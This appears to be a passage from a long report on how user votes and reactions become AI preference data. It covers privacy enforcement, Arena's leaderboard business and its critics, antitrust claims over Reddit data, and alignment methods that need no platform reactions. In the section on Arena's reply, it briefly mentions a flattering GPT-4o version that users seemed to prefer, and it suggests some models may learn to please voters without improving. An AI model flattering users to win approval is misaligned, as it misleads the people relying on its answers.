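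X had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok without asking them first. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took it to the High Court in Dublin, and X agreed to stop. Its undertaking covered only data it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 (The Record, *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*). Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* describes the result more broadly, as a permanent end to training on such posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful and transparent (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The inquiry appears to be still open.

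LinkedIn began training on European members' data in November 2025, with the setting on by default. Digital Watch's *LinkedIn default AI data sharing faces Dutch privacy watchdog scrutiny* lists the data as names, job titles, education, locations, skills, photos and public posts. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) reports that LinkedIn agreed to use less data from a shorter period and to filter out potentially sensitive material, such as trade union content, from some pages and groups. The DPC saw no need for further action at that point, but stressed that it had "not approved, or found compliant" the training.

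These cases suggest that a company can train on public posts in Europe if it gives enough notice, filters the data and offers an easy way to object. They don't establish that it can do the same with a private record of reactions.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to cover AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article in their text would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or run AI. Companies often rely on this ground already, but its use for training has been legally disputed (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

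The article is not yet law. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The Parliament, the member states and the Commission must then agree on a final text. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart.

Privacy campaigners oppose the change. noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Its founder, Max Schrems, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also thinks the member states' position would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

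Schrems's warning is probably too broad for private votes. Relying on legitimate interest requires passing the necessity and balancing tests, so the Dublin forum would still have to explain why vote totals weren't enough. The rules on sensitive data may matter more. The Commission's original proposal included an exemption for sensitive data that remain in a training set after the developer has tried to remove them. If a version of this exemption becomes law, it could remove the strongest objection to training on a whole voting log.

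The member states have also decided to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A coded voting log would therefore not be exempt from the GDPR merely because it contains no usernames.

### Erasing votes and taking them elsewhere

People in Europe can ask a company to erase their personal data, for example if they have withdrawn their consent, they have successfully objected, or the processing was unlawful. If the company has passed the data on, it must normally tell the recipients about the erasure. A company that sold individual voting records would therefore normally have to tell the buyer, but one that sold only vote totals generally would not.

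Erasing a vote from a database is easy, but removing its effect on a reward model is much harder. The developer can delete the vote, rebuild the training set and retrain the model. If pairs are labelled from vote totals, this would usually change nothing, because a single vote rarely decides which comment is preferred. In the split sauce example, erasing one upvote for comment A would still leave it ahead by 39 to 12.

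When each reaction is a separate training example, as with Meta's hearts, the developer can remove that example. Removing one heart from a million examples would barely change the model, though, and few companies would retrain a large model for one request. Researchers have developed methods that take less computation, such as training parts of a model on separate slices of the data so that only the part that used the removed example needs retraining. But if the reward model has already been used to train a chatbot, retraining the reward model doesn't change that chatbot.

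Regulators therefore advise people to object early. *LinkedIn and your data* (2025), from Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, told LinkedIn users that the AI could not "unlearn" their data once training had begun. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave such data out of future training, so their influence would fade as new models replaced old ones. This may be a reasonable compromise for a vote, which has a tiny influence to begin with, but it is less satisfactory for someone whose thumbs-down released a private conversation.

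The right to data portability lets people obtain their data in a machine-readable format and take them to another service. It covers data the person has provided, which European regulators interpret to include observed data, such as a search history. A list of someone's votes therefore qualifies. The right doesn't cover inferred data, such as the platform's estimate of a user's politics or a personal reward model trained on their votes. Users could still ask to see personal data that the platform had inferred about them.

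Portability applies only when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. A forum that records votes to provide its service probably meets this condition, but processing based only on legitimate interest does not. The exported list may also be of little use for training without the posts, which belong to other people. (Groups of users could pool their lists, but each member would have to request one.)

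### California and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal information. Californians can tell these businesses not to sell their personal information. "Sale" includes giving it to another company in return for anything valuable, so a platform that exchanged voting logs for AI software would be selling them. A business needs permission before it sells the personal information of anyone under 16.

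The law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made public, which covers most public forum posts. It also excludes information about a group once the business has removed individual identities, which covers most scores. A platform can therefore probably sell posts and scores even if a Californian user has opted out of sales.

Private voting logs aren't publicly available information, so a platform that wanted to sell them without triggering the opt-out rule would have to de-identify them. Nobody could reasonably be able to link the data to a person. The platform must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and require the buyer by contract to follow the same rules. Replacing usernames with codes probably wouldn't be enough, since researchers identified some Netflix subscribers from ratings released without names.

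The right to opt out of a sale doesn't apply when a platform trains its own model on its users' votes, because the platform isn't selling the votes. Under California law since 2025, personal information can exist inside an AI system that is capable of outputting it. This may help someone whose address a chatbot reveals, but it will rarely help users whose votes were used for training, because a reward model doesn't output votes.

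The FTC has a stronger remedy against companies that deceive people about their data, which is to order them to delete algorithms derived from it. Its first well-known order of this kind concerned Facebook likes. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had worked with an app developer who collected likes and other data from the app's users and millions of their Facebook friends, then used the data to predict people's personalities. In 2019 the FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy, so the order mattered more as a precedent than for its effect on the company.

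In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading people about when it used facial recognition and of keeping photos after users deactivated their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

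These orders followed alleged deception or breaches of children's privacy law, so they don't show that Americans can have a model deleted just because they never agreed to the training. A platform would be at greater risk if it had told users that their votes were anonymous and then sold logs that could identify them. If the FTC also had a case against the buyer, an order as broad as the one against Cambridge Analytica could cover the buyer's reward model and perhaps a chatbot trained with it.

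### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted faster than Europe's courts. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta disobeyed. The ANPD questioned Meta's reliance on legitimate interest and objected to unclear notices, obstacles to opting out, and the risk to children. The fine was small for a company of Meta's size, but Meta complied and suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil.

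The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users by e-mail and in its apps, simplify its objection form and exclude the accounts of people under 18. The dispute mainly concerned public posts, photos and captions, and the ANPD did not decide whether Meta could train on likes.

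## Public sites where people vote on AI answers

Visitors to Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, vote in order to judge AI models, unlike people who upvoted a recipe in 2012. They compare two models' answers, and Arena ranks the models by the results. Arena also sells private tests to the models' developers.

### How votes become a ranking

On Arena, a visitor writes a question and gets two answers, labelled Model A and Model B. They can continue the conversation before they vote for one answer, declare a tie or reject both. Arena chooses the models and shows their names only after the vote. Hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. Visitors can also pick two named models and compare them side by side. Arena collects those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking,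 according to its *FAQ*.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into a score for each model. Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins barely more than half. Arena can also rank two models that have never been compared directly by using their results against shared opponents.

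*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes on Arena and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgements. Voters may still prefer an answer for its length or neat formatting, and Arena now adjusts its rankings for style.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs* that the site had collected 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so presumably many visitors come to use a free chatbot.

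### From university project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 with a research group called LMSYS. LMSYS (2024) wrote in its policy that the project relied only on gifts of money and computing credits, with "no strings attached". The Next Web (2026) reports that two of the researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, turned the project into a company in April 2025 with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised them.

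| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100m | $600m | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150m | $1.7bn | $30m (December 2025) |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100m |
| October 2026 | $200m | $3.1bn | Above $100m |

The first row comes from *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. The January valuation comes from Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and the October figures come from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

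In September 2025, Arena launched its first paid product, a testing service for AI companies and other businesses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations that use its evaluations. Customers buy a quantity of battles, votes and prompts, and Arena's ordinary visitors judge the answers for free. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports that Arena also uses votes to train Max, a product that selects a model for each request.

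Arena's annual revenue is about $1.20 for every vote cast by June 2026. Reddit's first licences worked out at about 1.2 cents for each post and comment in its archive. Arena's customers also pay for testing and analysis, so $1.20 is not the price of a vote alone. But the gap is wide enough that developers probably value judgements of their own unreleased models far more than old forum threads.

The companies that Arena ranks are now its customers, which gives it a reason to please them. It also has a reason to rank them fairly, because nobody would pay for a test that people no longer trusted.

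### What voters permit and who receives the votes

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), visitors own what they submit but give Arena a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it, pass it on and "derive revenue or other remuneration" from it. The licence covers prompts, comments, questions and "other input", which probably includes votes. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) explicitly lists votes and ratings as user content, along with whether a visitor highlighted or copied an answer, so Arena can collect implicit feedback even from people who never vote.

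Arena may give this content to model developers for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". The choices it lists for users don't include a setting to refuse this. However, Europeans can object to uses based on legitimate interest, which is Arena's main legal ground for research and for improving its service.

Arena also states that it doesn't sell personal information as American state laws define a sale. It treats visitors who use a developer's model as having directed it to share their data with that developer, and California's law doesn't count a disclosure that the person directs as a sale. But visitors in a battle don't know whose models they are using until they have voted, so the claim that they directed Arena to share their data with a particular company is weak.

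The rules on sharing vote data have loosened since Arena was a university project. In 2024 LMSYS planned to publish 20% of the data periodically, including prompts, answers and the models' names. A developer could ask for early access to the part involving its own models, but LMSYS would later publish whatever it shared. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises to publish "portions" of the data. The policy contains neither the 20% limit nor the commitment to publish what developers receive, so Arena could give a customer far more data than it ever publishes.

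Arena's FAQ isn't entirely clear about what data the public gets. One entry describes sharing conversations in public research datasets, while another describes releases containing prompts, votes and the names of the paired models, but not full conversation logs. Outsiders can use the second kind of release to check a ranking, but they can't train a reward model on it without the models' answers. Arena promises to remove identifying details before sharing anything, but this protects voters less well if they describe themselves in a prompt.

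### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns unequal access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. The data came from public releases, leaderboard statistics, about 197,000 prompts sent to models made by the AI company Cohere, and 5,800 battles the researchers collected from the site themselves. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

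Developers could test unreleased models on Arena under codenames and then publish only the one they chose. The researchers found 27 such models from Meta before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, a method that is only roughly reliable.

To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer that can see both scores before choosing a version has an advantage over one that submits a single model.

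Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. By their estimate, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A single OpenAI or Google model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

These shares are based on how many battles each developer's models appeared in, so they don't show which developers received the votes. A developer that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends to it, but doesn't automatically learn which answer won. Under the policy at the time, developers could get at most a 20% sample of the votes from Arena. The inequality Singh and colleagues measured is therefore mainly in access to people's questions. How many votes each company has received is not public.

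Questions are valuable too, partly because some are asked again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To test what a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They compared the copies with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

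| Arena's share of training data | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers may be learning to please Arena's visitors without improving their models in general. They may be right, but a multiple-choice test barely measures conversational ability, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that has become better at conversation from one that has only learned to please visitors. The experiment also used Arena's data as examples to imitate rather than as preferences, so it doesn't show how much the votes add.

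The study's last criticism was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, but the questions visitors ask change over time. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of all four.

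### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena rejected much of this in a point-by-point response. It said open models made up 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's share for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and found that choosing the best of several variants raised the published score. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. In Arena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical models gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

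Arena's number is believable. With 3,000 votes and no ties, a model's score has a typical error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. Ties would reduce that a little. Luck also explains the gap between Cohere's identical copies, because their margins of error overlapped. New votes after release gradually remove the advantage.

Luck is only part of the problem the study describes. Meta's 27 variants presumably differed, so the one voters liked best may really have been more pleasing than the others. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good test should help a developer find its best model. But the version people like best is not always the best one, as OpenAI found when users in its own trial seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response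 skipped over this point. He argued that letting companies hide their weaker scores encourages them to game the ranking and deprives everyone else of useful information.

Arena denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including models that handle images, which it said was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also denied having a secret policy. Its 2024 policy described testing unreleased models but didn't mention testing dozens of variants at once, so a small lab could easily not have realised that this was allowed.

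Arena has since changed several rules. Under its current policy, all developers may test multiple variants. Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It keeps a public list of retired models and removes a model from the ranking if the released version differs from the one it tested early. Arena has not adopted the study's two most important proposals, a fixed limit on variants and publication of every score.

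The policy also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between publicly available models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. The actual share may be much lower, but visitors who think they are contributing to a public ranking may often be helping a company choose between unreleased versions of its model.

### Sites that pay voters or sell their judgements

Yupp tried to share some of the money with voters. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million in funding, let people compare answers from hundreds of models, and offered them cryptocurrency rewards. Its chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said in the launch announcement that one person's feedback might be unreliable but that data from millions of users would help developers improve their models (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

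Yupp closed in 2026, less than a year after its launch. It had signed up 1.3 million people and had several AI labs as customers, but its founders said that demand was not strong enough, according to TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*. Gupta blamed how quickly models had improved and the shift towards agents, which use tools to carry out whole tasks. A quick vote between two answers is less useful for judging a task that takes an hour. Arena faced the same shift and has added an Agent Mode, so the change in technology doesn't fully explain why Yupp failed. Arena had also spent two years building an audience that votes without pay.

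Design Arena works more like Arena. People use it for free, while AI labs pay for private evaluations and preference data. Design Arena announced $7.9 million in funding in August 2026. Sacra estimates that it had about 5.3 million users and roughly ten employees that month.

Arena forbids paying or accepting money for votes. The rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise buy its way up the ranking, and people paid per vote would have a reason to click without reading. It also stops voters from charging for work that Arena can charge for. Developers do pay for human judgement when they want experts. The Next Web reports that Mercor, which supplies paid specialists for AI training, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue earlier in 2026, about ten times Arena's figure in June.

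### Have Arena's voters agreed to more?

Arena's voters come to the site to judge AI models, and are told in its FAQ that developers use the results to improve their models. They would find it hard to claim surprise at that use of their votes. People who voted on forums years ago had no such notice.

Voters probably know much less about the business. Someone can understand that their vote affects a public ranking without realising that it may also be part of a test a company has paid for. When a model is unreleased, voters see only a codename after voting, and can't tell from it who made the model. People who voted in 2024 were also helping a university project funded by gifts, and could not have known that it would become a company worth $3.1 billion. But LMSYS had collected little more than 800,000 votes by then, about 1% of the total in June 2026, so nearly all of Arena's votes are more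 recent.

Arena's voters also share more information than forum voters do. A forum upvote is usually on a post that is already public, while an Arena vote comes with the visitor's own question, which may be about their health or job. Arena warns people not to enter anything they wouldn't want published, but someone who came for free access to an expensive chatbot may not think of the site as public. Visitors' consent is fairly strong for the vote but much weaker for the conversation attached to it.

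Arena could make two small changes to give visitors more control over how their votes and conversations are used. It could mark battles that belong to a private test, without naming the developer, and let visitors decline them. It could also let people vote in the public ranking without sharing their conversations with developers, except those that need them to produce an answer. Both changes would leave Arena with less data to sell.

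## Whether concentrated preference data decides who can align models

Arena's votes are on one company's servers, as are ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Meta AI's hearts. It is tempting to conclude that these companies will control alignment. The argument has four steps:

1. A few firms hold most people's reactions to AI.
2. Other developers can't buy those reactions or collect their own equivalent.
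3. A developer needs such data to align a model well.
4. Those firms therefore decide which models are aligned, and to whose preferences.

Preference data is as concentrated as the argument assumes, and the most useful reactions aren't for sale. But developers have built helpful models without them, so the argument doesn't explain who can make a good chatbot. It better explains who can learn what a particular group of people wants, although a modest budget can buy a lot of that knowledge too.

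### Who holds the reactions

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues counted about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May, and Google reported 650 million for its Gemini app in October. The companies don't publish how many answers get a reaction. Meta AI's users sent hearts to about one message in a thousand, and if ChatGPT's users reacted at the same rate, OpenAI would collect about 18 million reactions a week.

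Outside the big AI products, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Its team believed this was the largest curated collection so far, but AI models supplied most of the judgements. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Alibaba's Qwen team, made about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of answers from 1,500 paid participants. The table shows how long ChatGPT would take to match each collection at 18 million reactions a week.

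| Collection | Size | Main source of judgements | Time for ChatGPT to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, June 2026 | 82 million votes | Visitors | 32 days |
| Skywork | 40 million pairs | AI models | 16 days |
| WorldPM | 15 million pairs | Stack Exchange voters | 6 days |
| SHP | 385,000 pairs | Reddit voters | 3.6 hours |
| PRISM | 68,371 ratings | Paid participants | 38 minutes |

These figures are rough. A thumbs-up gives the developer less information than a pair, because it rates one answer instead of comparing two. But the estimate leaves out implicit feedback, which is far more plentiful.

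### What extra users add

More users give a developer more reactions, which may help it improve the model and attract still more users. Part of this advantage is speed. Suppose a chatbot gets hearts on a share p of its messages, and its developer wants to detect a change of size δ between two versions. For the change to be twice its standard error, each version needs about

n = 8p / δ²

messages. If p is 0.1% and the developer wants to detect a 5% relative change, δ is 0.005 percentage points and n is 3.2 million. ChatGPT's 2025 traffic would supply both versions with enough messages in under four minutes. A chatbot with 100,000 messages a day would need 64 days. Real tests take longer, because people behave differently at different times, but a small developer still has to wait much longer to learn whether a change worked.

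Web search is the best-documented precedent. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that user data helped it improve its results. No AI company has published a comparable measurement of how much its model would improve if its number of users doubled.

WorldPM comes closest to measuring the value of more votes. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on growing numbers of Stack Exchange pairs. More votes made the models steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or missing parts. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest didn't improve at all. But more votes didn't help on tests of which answer people liked better, where performance levelled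 off at around 3 million pairs and sometimes got worse.

The researchers suspect that the tests partly explain this. Models trained on more votes gave less weight to length and formatting, which many of the people and AI judges behind the tests seemed to favor. After adjusting for style, the largest model scored higher than the medium-sized one on most of these tests, but additional votes still showed no benefit. Extra votes also can't make a single score reflect conflicting tastes.

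Uncurated data can add even less. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their early training set, the resulting model was no better than the one they had started with. A company with reactions to its own model's answers may keep benefiting from more data for longer, since that data fits the model better. But these results give little reason to think that a hundred times as many reactions would make a model even twice as well aligned.

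### What others can buy or collect

There is no public market for the reactions that OpenAI, Google and Meta collect in their own chatbots. Other developers can license forum data, buy tests from Arena, hire annotators, or build a product and collect reactions themselves. Yupp's closure shows how hard it is to attract enough users.

Forum votes are the easiest of these to replace. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. They then measured how often it agreed with Arena's voters and how well it did on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

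| Source of votes | Agreement with Arena voters | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange's maths site only | 62.9% | 83.3% |

Votes from Stack Exchange, whose data anyone can download, were more useful than votes from Reddit, whose data Google pays for. Votes on mathematics alone did about as well as votes from the whole network. The test may understate the value of Reddit votes, because the researchers chose pairs by net votes and an early comment may have won because it had more time to collect them. Still, a developer without a Reddit licence seems able to replace most of the preference data it lacks.

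AI companies also restrict how others can use their models' answers. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. These bans affect preference data because a record that someone preferred one answer to another is useless for training without the answers. If a group of ChatGPT users pooled the answers they liked and disliked and trained a rival chatbot on them, they would probably break OpenAI's terms.

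The bans are contract terms, so they may not bind someone who finds the answers in a public dataset. Copyright is unlikely to stop that use, since American law protects only human authorship and OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user. Breaches are also hard to prevent. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek had already released its own model by then.

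A developer who wants to follow the rules can use open models instead. DeepSeek's R1 licence allows people to train other models on its answers, and Meta dropped its general ban on doing so with Llama 3.1, though it set conditions on naming. The bans therefore make it harder to copy the very best models, but they do less to stop anyone from making preference data.

### SerpApi's antitrust counterclaims

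Reddit already faces a legal challenge over who can access its data. On 28 August 2026 SerpApi, the scraping company that Reddit is suing in New York, accused Reddit of monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. SerpApi makes two such claims and asks the court for four declarations of the parties' rights, according to Rijo. It also wants an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times its losses.

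The claims rest on the separate robots.txt file that Reddit has served to Google since 1 July 2024. SerpApi alleges that the change shut out the search engines Mojeek, Qwant, Bing and DuckDuckGo. On 4 July a director at Merj, a technical consultancy, used Google's testing tool to show that Google's crawler was still receiving a file that allowed it to crawl Reddit. Mojeek's chief executive described the change as "killing everything for search but Google".

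SerpApi argues that the timing shows Reddit's motive. Reddit says Google's SearchGuard protects Reddit users' copyrights, but Google introduced SearchGuard about six months after Reddit shut out the other crawlers. SerpApi also relies on Reddit's privacy policy, under which users direct Reddit to share their posts "publicly and freely". MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026) quotes SerpApi's allegation that Reddit wanted to "extract huge sums of money from those able and willing to pay".

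Reddit's earlier statements suggest how it might respond to the counterclaims. In 2024 it said it had changed its robots.txt file because some search companies refused to make enforceable promises, not because of its Google licence. In its October 2025 complaint, Reddit said it grants access to companies that agree to safeguards, as Google and OpenAI had. Loeb & Loeb describe Reddit's content protection policies as central to those agreements.

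*Monopolization and Related Offenses*, a chapter from a legal reference work, lists two elements of monopolisation. SerpApi must show that Reddit has monopoly power in a relevant market and that Reddit gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct. Section 2 also covers attempted monopolisation, which requires anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

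Defining the market may be SerpApi's hardest task. If the market is online discussion, Reddit competes with X, Quora, Facebook and many others. If it is only Reddit's own threads, SerpApi has to persuade the court that nothing else is a reasonable substitute, and courts rarely accept one company's product as a whole market. If it is web search, Google is the dominant firm and Reddit is only its supplier. The Supreme Court also held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist is free, with narrow exceptions, to choose its business partners.

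SerpApi must also show that reduced competition harmed it. In *Reddit promised its users an open internet then it closed the door*, SerpApi complains that Reddit's "exclusive agreement with Google" is holding back a search engine that SerpApi is building. It also insists that it doesn't sell access to Reddit content. A court may struggle to value the harm to a search engine that hasn't launched.

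The word "exclusive" is also disputable. OpenAI has a Reddit licence, though Google is the only large search engine known to have one. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* explains that the remaining dispute in Google's case against SerpApi concerns content that Google licenses "on a non-exclusive basis". Google amended its complaint on 10 August and relied on its confidential contract with Reddit. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* points out that SerpApi may now be able to demand the contract as evidence. The contract could show whether Google asked Reddit to keep Google's rivals out.

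Even if SerpApi won everything it wants, the effect on preference data would be small. Search engines might regain access to Reddit's pages, including the public scores, but nobody would gain access to Reddit's private voting log or to the reactions people give ChatGPT.

### Aligning a model without platform reactions

Developers have several substitutes for reactions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and revise its own answers to follow them. The model then used the principles to pick the less harmful answer from each of many pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices without any human ratings of harmfulness, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

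AI feedback has since become the usual way to build large preference datasets cheaply. *TaP* (2025) used AI models to create a Chinese dataset of 261,874 items, while a human-labelled Chinese dataset in its comparison has 16,918. Tülu 3, the open model from the non-profit Ai2, learned mainly from preferences that GPT-4o supplied. Ai2 made many of the preference pairs for Olmo 3, released in November 2025, without a judge. It paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model and marked the large model's answer as preferred.

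A program can often check answers in mathematics and code. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model called R1-Zero could learn to reason at length from such checks alone, with no preference data. But R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek trained the finished product, R1, to be helpful and harmless, it also used preference-based reward models. Training on checkable tasks can make a model competent, but it doesn't cover questions such as how to comfort a grieving person.

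Human reactions still influenced these models indirectly. GPT-4o learned partly from people's preferences, so Tülu 3 inherited some of those preferences when GPT-4o judged its answers. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the preferred answers used to train Olmo 3, and Qwen's developers have also trained on preferences. An open developer doesn't need to collect reactions itself, but it may still depend on what other companies learned from theirs.

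The best direct comparison of human and AI judgement comes from Liu and colleagues. They started with a reward model trained on a small, trusted dataset, added more public pairs and tried different ways of filtering them. Filtering by AI models alone raised the average score on their tests by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. This seems to favour anyone who holds human data, but a second experiment shows that the method of judging mattered greatly.

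| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

When people simply read two answers and chose one, the model improved by only 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 points between the three batches of data before the experiment. Most of the benefit came from slow, careful checking, which a company can pay for. A quick thumbs-up is much closer to the simple choice between answers that barely helped.

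Careful selection also makes up for a lack of data. An early version of the Skywork model overtook the previous best open reward model after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million available at the time. It had 8 billion parameters, while the previous best had 70 billion. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to select from users' own reactions. The developer shows each user answers from two models, one expected to be better, and uses the pattern of choices to estimate who is rating carefully. Such a filter could save a lot of money, but it might also discard ratings from people with unusual but sincere tastes.

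It is hard to tell which judgements are right, though. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked existing datasets with a separate reward model and found that it often disagreed with both GPT-4's ratings and averaged human scores. The reward model could be wrong in some of these cases. Liu and colleagues' tests have a similar weakness, because higher scores on RewardBench don't reliably lead to better results elsewhere. One of their other tests uses votes from Arena, so even developers who train without platform reactions may need some to evaluate their models.

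Forum votes still help developers, especially those with little other preference data. Anthropic was still using them to begin training its reward models in 2022, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). WorldPM tested whether starting this way still helped. In one experiment, a reward model chose the best of 64 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and an AI judge scored the result on ArenaHard. With only about 7,000 expert comparisons for fine-tuning, starting from forum votes raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3. With 800,000 comparisons, the gain was half as large, from 72.4 to 74.6. In the same test with 72-billion-parameter models, the gain was about one point with the smaller dataset and under half a point with the larger one.

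A developer without a popular product can therefore build a helpful model with AI feedback, public data and some paid checking. The developer will probably fall behind where faults only show up in real use, such as in long conversations or code that has to keep working in a company's software. That is a serious commercial disadvantage, but it doesn't prevent the developer from aligning a model.

### Learning what a particular public wants

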